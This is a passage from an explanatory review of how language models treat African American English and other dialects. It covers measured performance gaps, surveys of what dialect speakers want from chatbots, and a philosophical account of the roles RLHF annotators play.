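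Elle also compared gradients, which describe how training on a text would change a model's weights. If a model learns much the same thing from two texts, their gradients should be similar. The average similarity was 0.35 between a question and its AAE version, compared with 0.57 between two unrelated questions in standard English. Elle concludes that dialect content is harder for models to learn from.

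The result shows that wording has a large effect on what a model learns, but it doesn't show that the model learns less from AAE. These gradients cover the prediction of every word in the question, so they reflect its wording as well as its content. Two unrelated standard English questions share grammar, spelling and perhaps a format, and training on either would help the model predict all three. Training on AAE would teach the model different forms, which it needs to learn the dialect.

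Aligned models were also less accurate on the reasoning questions when these were in AAE. They lost 3.09 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points when Elle added random errors to the standard version or translated it. AAE and the random errors made the text harder to predict by similar amounts (0.29 and 0.22 nats on average), so unpredictability alone does not explain the larger loss. The hidden states for AAE were also closer to those for standard English than the hidden states for most of the other altered texts were, so similar hidden states do not guarantee equally good answers. Some of the loss could come from rewriting the questions in another dialect, which can change a detail that random typing errors would leave intact.

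Elle found the prediction gap in base models but measured the accuracy loss in aligned ones, and did not test whether the gap causes the loss. Elle trained no models, and acknowledges that the study therefore cannot identify when the disparities arise. Alignment could still widen a gap that began in pre-training, as it may have done in the guessing-game experiment by Ryan and colleagues.

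## What dialect speakers want, and what annotators are asked to decide

Tests of reward scores, refusals and hidden states can show that a model treats a dialect differently, but not what the dialect's speakers would prefer. Surveys and interviews, most of them with speakers of African American English (AAE), suggest that many people want a chatbot to understand their dialect but not always to reply in it. A company that hires dialect speakers as annotators therefore needs to be clear about what it is asking them to judge.

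### When Black Americans want a chatbot to use AAE

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE about seven applications, including a work assistant, a customer-service bot, autocomplete for emails and text messages, and an avatar that teaches an online course. For each one, participants chose whether the system should always use standard English, always use AAE, match the user's variety automatically or offer a manual switch. They could also say they had no preference as long as the system worked.

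Participants most often chose standard English or the manual switch. They favoured standard English for emails and other formal settings, and were more open to automatic matching in text messages. The researchers conclude that Black Americans want to decide when a model uses AAE. That is a fair reading, although participants gave up nothing by asking for a switch, and some might never use it. The sample was also fairly well educated, with 81 of the 104 participants having attended at least some college.

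A group of 228 Black Americans then judged how well models write AAE. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral continued passages from interviews with Black Americans, and the annotators did not know whether a person or a model had produced each continuation. They rated their agreement with several statements from −2 to +2:

| Statement | Interviewees' own words | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
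| Contains features of AAE | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Sounds like a Black American | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sounds like someone mocking Black speech | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| Would offend me if a chatbot said it | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 |

On average, the annotators found the models' AAE authentic and inoffensive. But they saw more dialect features in it than in the interviewees' own speech, and Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers may find this excessive. Results were worse for tweets, where annotators slightly agreed that Llama's continuations mocked Black speech (+0.14, compared with −0.79 for the original posts). Without real examples of AAE in the prompt, the models often ignored the instructions, refused or drifted off the subject, so a user who simply asks for AAE may get something less convincing.

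### How AAE speakers rate a chatbot that uses AAE

When AAE speakers compare written chatbots, they tend to prefer the one that uses standard English. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) took 100 conversations in which a chatbot plays a role such as teacher, doctor or receptionist. Three language models each translated the chatbot's side into light, medium and heavy AAE. Twelve university students who often used AAE rated these nine versions and one in standard English.

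The standard English version scored best on every quality, with especially large gaps in trustworthiness and in how well the chatbot's way of speaking suited its role. Scores generally fell as the AAE became heavier.

The translations changed more than the dialect, however. In one conversation, the standard English teacher offers to look at a pupil's work, while one of Claude's AAE versions begins "Baby, I know how that math can be rough sometimes". A student could find this unsuitable for a teacher because of "Baby", not because of AAE. Raters also commented that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompt had asked for a middle-aged woman. The user's side of each conversation stayed in standard English, so the students were judging a chatbot that used AAE with someone who had not, rather than one that replied to AAE speakers in their own dialect.

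With spoken chatbots, by contrast, eight students preferred standard English wording in an African American voice to the same wording in a standard American voice, and light AAE in the African American voice also made the chatbot seem warmer. The gains were modest, though, and because each voice imitated a recording of one person, the students may have been reacting to the speaker rather than the accent.

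Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested written suggestions with many more people. They showed 498 AAE speakers two short videos and asked difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a watch. A simulated chatbot suggested answers in standard English for one video and in AAE for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. They accepted more suggestions from the standard English chatbot, trusted it more and found it less frustrating.

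In a parallel experiment, 487 speakers of Queer slang also relied more on the standard English chatbot. But they didn't clearly prefer either chatbot, and the one that used their slang gave them a stronger sense of interacting with someone. The results for AAE speakers therefore may not hold for other groups. The task was also more like a quiz than a casual chat, and Sandoval's participants were more open to AAE in casual chats.

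Finch and colleagues suggest that people may trust standard English partly because most technology has always used it. If so, these ratings describe what AAE speakers want from today's chatbots, and their preferences could change as they get used to better ones.

### The effort of being understood

AAE speakers who prefer answers in standard English may still not be content to write or speak it themselves. Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies’ Performance Disparities*, interviewed 19 AAE speakers in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Most of them talked about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

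The interviewees described extra work that accuracy figures don't measure. Some made their voices sound "more white", and others gave up on speech and typed. One, who interviews Black patients for research, had to correct automatic transcripts by hand. Another let a daughter talk to the family's Google Home because it never understood. For some, the effort was also personal. As one put it, "I got to change me to interface with this technology". Another objected that the writing tool Grammarly treated AAE as a typing error, saying "I meant what I said." But one interviewee who had turned off autocorrect for text messages loved it for emails, much like the participants in the later survey.

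Nineteen people, some recruited through a technology company's internal message boards, can't show how common these experiences are, but measurements from the same period support their complaint. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which speech recognition systems from companies including Apple, Amazon and Google had an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Early chatbots also handled written dialect poorly. Smith and colleagues describe a study in which native speakers of eight non-standard varieties of English reviewed ChatGPT's replies to messages in those varieties. The reviewers rated these replies 10% worse for comprehension, 12% worse for condescension and 22% worse for demeaning content than replies to messages in standard American and British English.

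### Features people use and features they accept from a model

Even people who want a reply in their dialect may not want all of its features. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) studied nine national varieties of English, including Irish, Nigerian and Indian English but not AAE. For each grammatical feature in a standard database, linguists and other native speakers judged how common it is among speakers and, separately, whether a model should use it in its own writing. They all considered the "like" in "I am, like, really tired" common, and all said a model should not use it.

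Depending on the variety, the annotators said that models should avoid up to 90% of the features in the database. The database is partly out of date, and annotators agreed with its ratings only 34% of the time even when they were describing what people say. Some of the 90% are probably features that hardly anyone uses now, so the figure does not measure how much of their own grammar speakers reject.

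In a second, more informative test, three native speakers of each of six varieties compared a reply that used only the approved features with one that used everything speakers might say. On average they preferred the restrained reply in 81% of pairs and the fuller one in 4%. The difference was smaller for Indian English, at 53% and 6%, with no preference in the remaining pairs. Both replies were in the dialect, so the test doesn't show whether speakers prefer a model to use dialect or standard American English.

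Oh and colleagues also found that the best of the 17 models they tested identified the variety of a conversation only about 70% of the time, and often misclassified Canadian English as American. A chatbot that matches the user's variety automatically will therefore sometimes use the wrong one, which is a good reason to offer the manual switch that many of Sandoval's participants wanted.

### Three separate demands

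A dialect speaker can want to be understood, to be answered in dialect and to have their values counted, and a chatbot can meet one of these demands without the others. A British customer who tells a shopping agent to buy red pants wants underwear. The agent might buy underwear but confirm the order in American English, or it might write "colour" and "cheers" but buy trousers. Neither result shows whether British people influenced what the agent refuses to buy.

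The remedies also differ. To help a model understand a dialect, developers mostly need more text in the dialect and tests with its speakers. For answers in dialect, users need a way to ask for them, and the model has to write the dialect without caricature. Reward models that score standard English replies higher, even after a question in AAE, may suit users who want standard English, but they work against anyone who asks for something else. To take people's values into account, developers have to find out what those people think about contested questions, which they could do entirely in standard English.

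### Three roles for an annotator

The third demand raises the question of what an annotator's judgement is for. In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely specify this, and distinguishes three possible roles.

In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge. If the designers think an annotator got a case wrong, they have no reason to defer to the annotator. The annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT project fit this role, since OpenAI chose them partly for their agreement with its researchers.

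In the second, annotators supply evidence that the designers don't already have. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a medicine dose is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers. So designers who disagree with the annotators have a reason to change their minds. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because it mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

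In the third role, authority, the annotators' decision gives designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is wrong, much as a losing party accepts a vote. The reason comes from who the annotators are, whether or not they are right. Coyne argues that one annotator alone lacks this authority, but a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to accept their decisions. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

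Confusing these roles can defeat the purpose of hiring annotators. A company that wants a representative panel but removes people who disagree with its staff ends up with a panel that represents its staff. High agreement between annotators is a good sign if they are all trying to apply one policy or establish one fact, but if they are supposed to reflect a divided public, it may mean the company chose people who are too similar.

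### One phrase in each role

One text in Sandoval's study shows how the roles differ. GPT-4o mini continued an interview about a school with "Girl, you ain't seen nothin' yet!" and then said of the teachers, "they be lookin' out for the kids". One annotator strongly agreed that this would be offensive from a chatbot, although annotators on average did not find the model's interview continuations offensive.

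| Role | Question for the annotator | When dialect or membership matters | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this fit company policy? | Annotators must understand the text | As error, which designers can correct |
| Evidence about a fact | What does "they be lookin' out" mean? | Knowledge of AAE matters, whoever has it | As a sign that someone is wrong |
| Evidence about preferences | Would AAE speakers find this offensive from a chatbot? | The sample should reflect AAE speakers, or know their views well | As information, by recording the share who object |
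| Authority | Should our chatbot talk like this? | Members count as representatives of the people affected | By a fair procedure, such as a vote |

Knowing the dialect matters in every row, because nobody can judge a phrase they have misread, but belonging to the community matters only in the last two. A linguist who isn't Black could explain that *be* marks a habit here, but couldn't say on behalf of AAE speakers whether they would welcome the phrase from a machine.

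Coyne treats offensiveness as a question about a community's preferences, which leaves open which community to ask. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 Americans, of whom 100 speak AAE, and that 60 of the AAE speakers and 90 of the other 900 find the phrase offensive. Overall, 15% object, but 60% of AAE speakers do. If the chatbot will use the phrase with AAE speakers, the second figure is the relevant one, and the overall result would hide it even if the sample represented the whole country perfectly. A national panel with authority would also approve the phrase by a large majority. Coyne recognises this problem and accepts that a fair procedure may give a minority more weight than its numbers would.

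It is less clear who should decide whether a chatbot replies in AAE at all. Coyne leaves matters of style, such as an excited or a neutral tone, largely to the company, because it owns the product and others have no right to a say. But Coyne also thinks the community should decide whether a tone is culturally appropriate, and replying in AAE could be either kind of question. Smith and colleagues object that a few companies now make such choices, although the right answer depends on the norms of communities that rarely have a say. The survey suggests a partial solution, which is to let users choose the variety. Neither the company nor a panel would then have to pick one for everybody, though someone would still have to judge whether the model's AAE is any good.

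### The case for hiring more dialect speakers

The simplest argument for hiring dialect speakers is that they are less likely to misread the text. Most of the white listeners in Rickford's experiment misunderstood "She bin married", and an annotator who makes that kind of mistake is of no use in any of the three roles. Even a company that only wants annotators to apply its own policy needs people who can understand the messages they are judging, though Coyne calls worries about representation "simply misplaced" in that case.

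Dialect speakers may also notice harms that others miss. Coyne argues that outsiders often can't anticipate how a decision will hurt a group, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. A pool of annotators meant to find such harms should include a wide range of people, even if their proportions don't match the population. The proportions do matter when measuring public opinion. A company could therefore need a handful of AAE speakers from different regions and generations to look for harms, and a much larger sample to estimate what AAE speakers think.

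Several of the AAE speakers whom Cunningham and colleagues interviewed blamed the failures of voice assistants on a lack of Black developers and of Black speakers in the data. These were the interviewees' own theories, so they do not establish the cause.

### Objections and replies

No group of speakers has a single view. Sandoval's participants chose different options for the same situation, and in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, people within each demographic group often disagreed about which answers were toxic. Some people with no settled opinion also change their answers when asked again. Because answers vary, researchers shouldn't treat one AAE speaker as a spokesperson, but they should still ask speakers what they think. A larger sample can show that a community is divided, and a reward model can preserve that division if it keeps the whole range of ratings. This variation matters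 less when the question is what a phrase means, because speakers usually agree on that.

Recruitment can also become tokenism. One of Cunningham's interviewees doubted that a diverse team was enough: "do those people feel comfortable enough to speak up on the issue?" A company might hire dialect speakers, give them instructions that reward standard English, overrule them when they object and then advertise their involvement. Coyne warns of what might be called "responsibility laundering", in which a company appears to hand part of a decision to experts or the public but keeps control, and so seems less responsible for any harm than it is.

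This objection is convincing when a company changes only whom it hires. The company can answer it by publishing the annotators' instructions and stating which of their decisions it can overturn. It could also admit that most of its annotators only apply its policy. That would be less flattering than claiming to represent the public, but it would make clear who is responsible.

More troublingly, better handling of dialect could help people who want to deceive or watch its speakers. Smith and colleagues mention Russian disinformation accounts that posed as Black people online, and warn that bots fluent in a dialect could infiltrate a community's private spaces. They also criticise a popular ChatGPT extension that offers "Gen Z slang" but often produces AAE, without crediting the Black communities where the expressions began.

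Refusing to build these abilities also harms dialect speakers, because it leaves them with a worse service and makes their language less visible. Keeping AAE speakers out of annotation would not prevent imitation, since the models in Sandoval's study could already write AAE that Black Americans found authentic. Developers can reduce the risk of imitation by improving a model's understanding of a dialect without making it write the dialect by default. That does not protect speakers from surveillance, which depends on understanding. Protecting them from surveillance requires limits on who may use the system and for what. Smith and colleagues argue that communities should have more control over such decisions and more ownership of the technology.

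Some safety rules should be the same for everyone. The dose at which a medicine becomes dangerous doesn't depend on what a community believes or how annotators vote. Coyne accepts this, and says that developers should judge such cases by evidence. But a rule can still fail if a model or an annotator doesn't recognise a dangerous request in dialect, so developers need dialect speakers to help apply it.

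Other rules leave more room for disagreement. What counts as an insult depends on the people involved, and Coyne would give a representative group the final say on whether a chatbot should take sides in a political dispute. Coyne therefore recommends separate annotation processes for different qualities instead of a single judgement of which answer is better. A developer could ask pharmacists about doses, AAE speakers about insults in AAE and a representative panel about politics. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide which judgement takes priority when they conflict. Coyne leaves that problem open, but points out that developers who reduce several values to a single score have already settled it, usually without explaining how.
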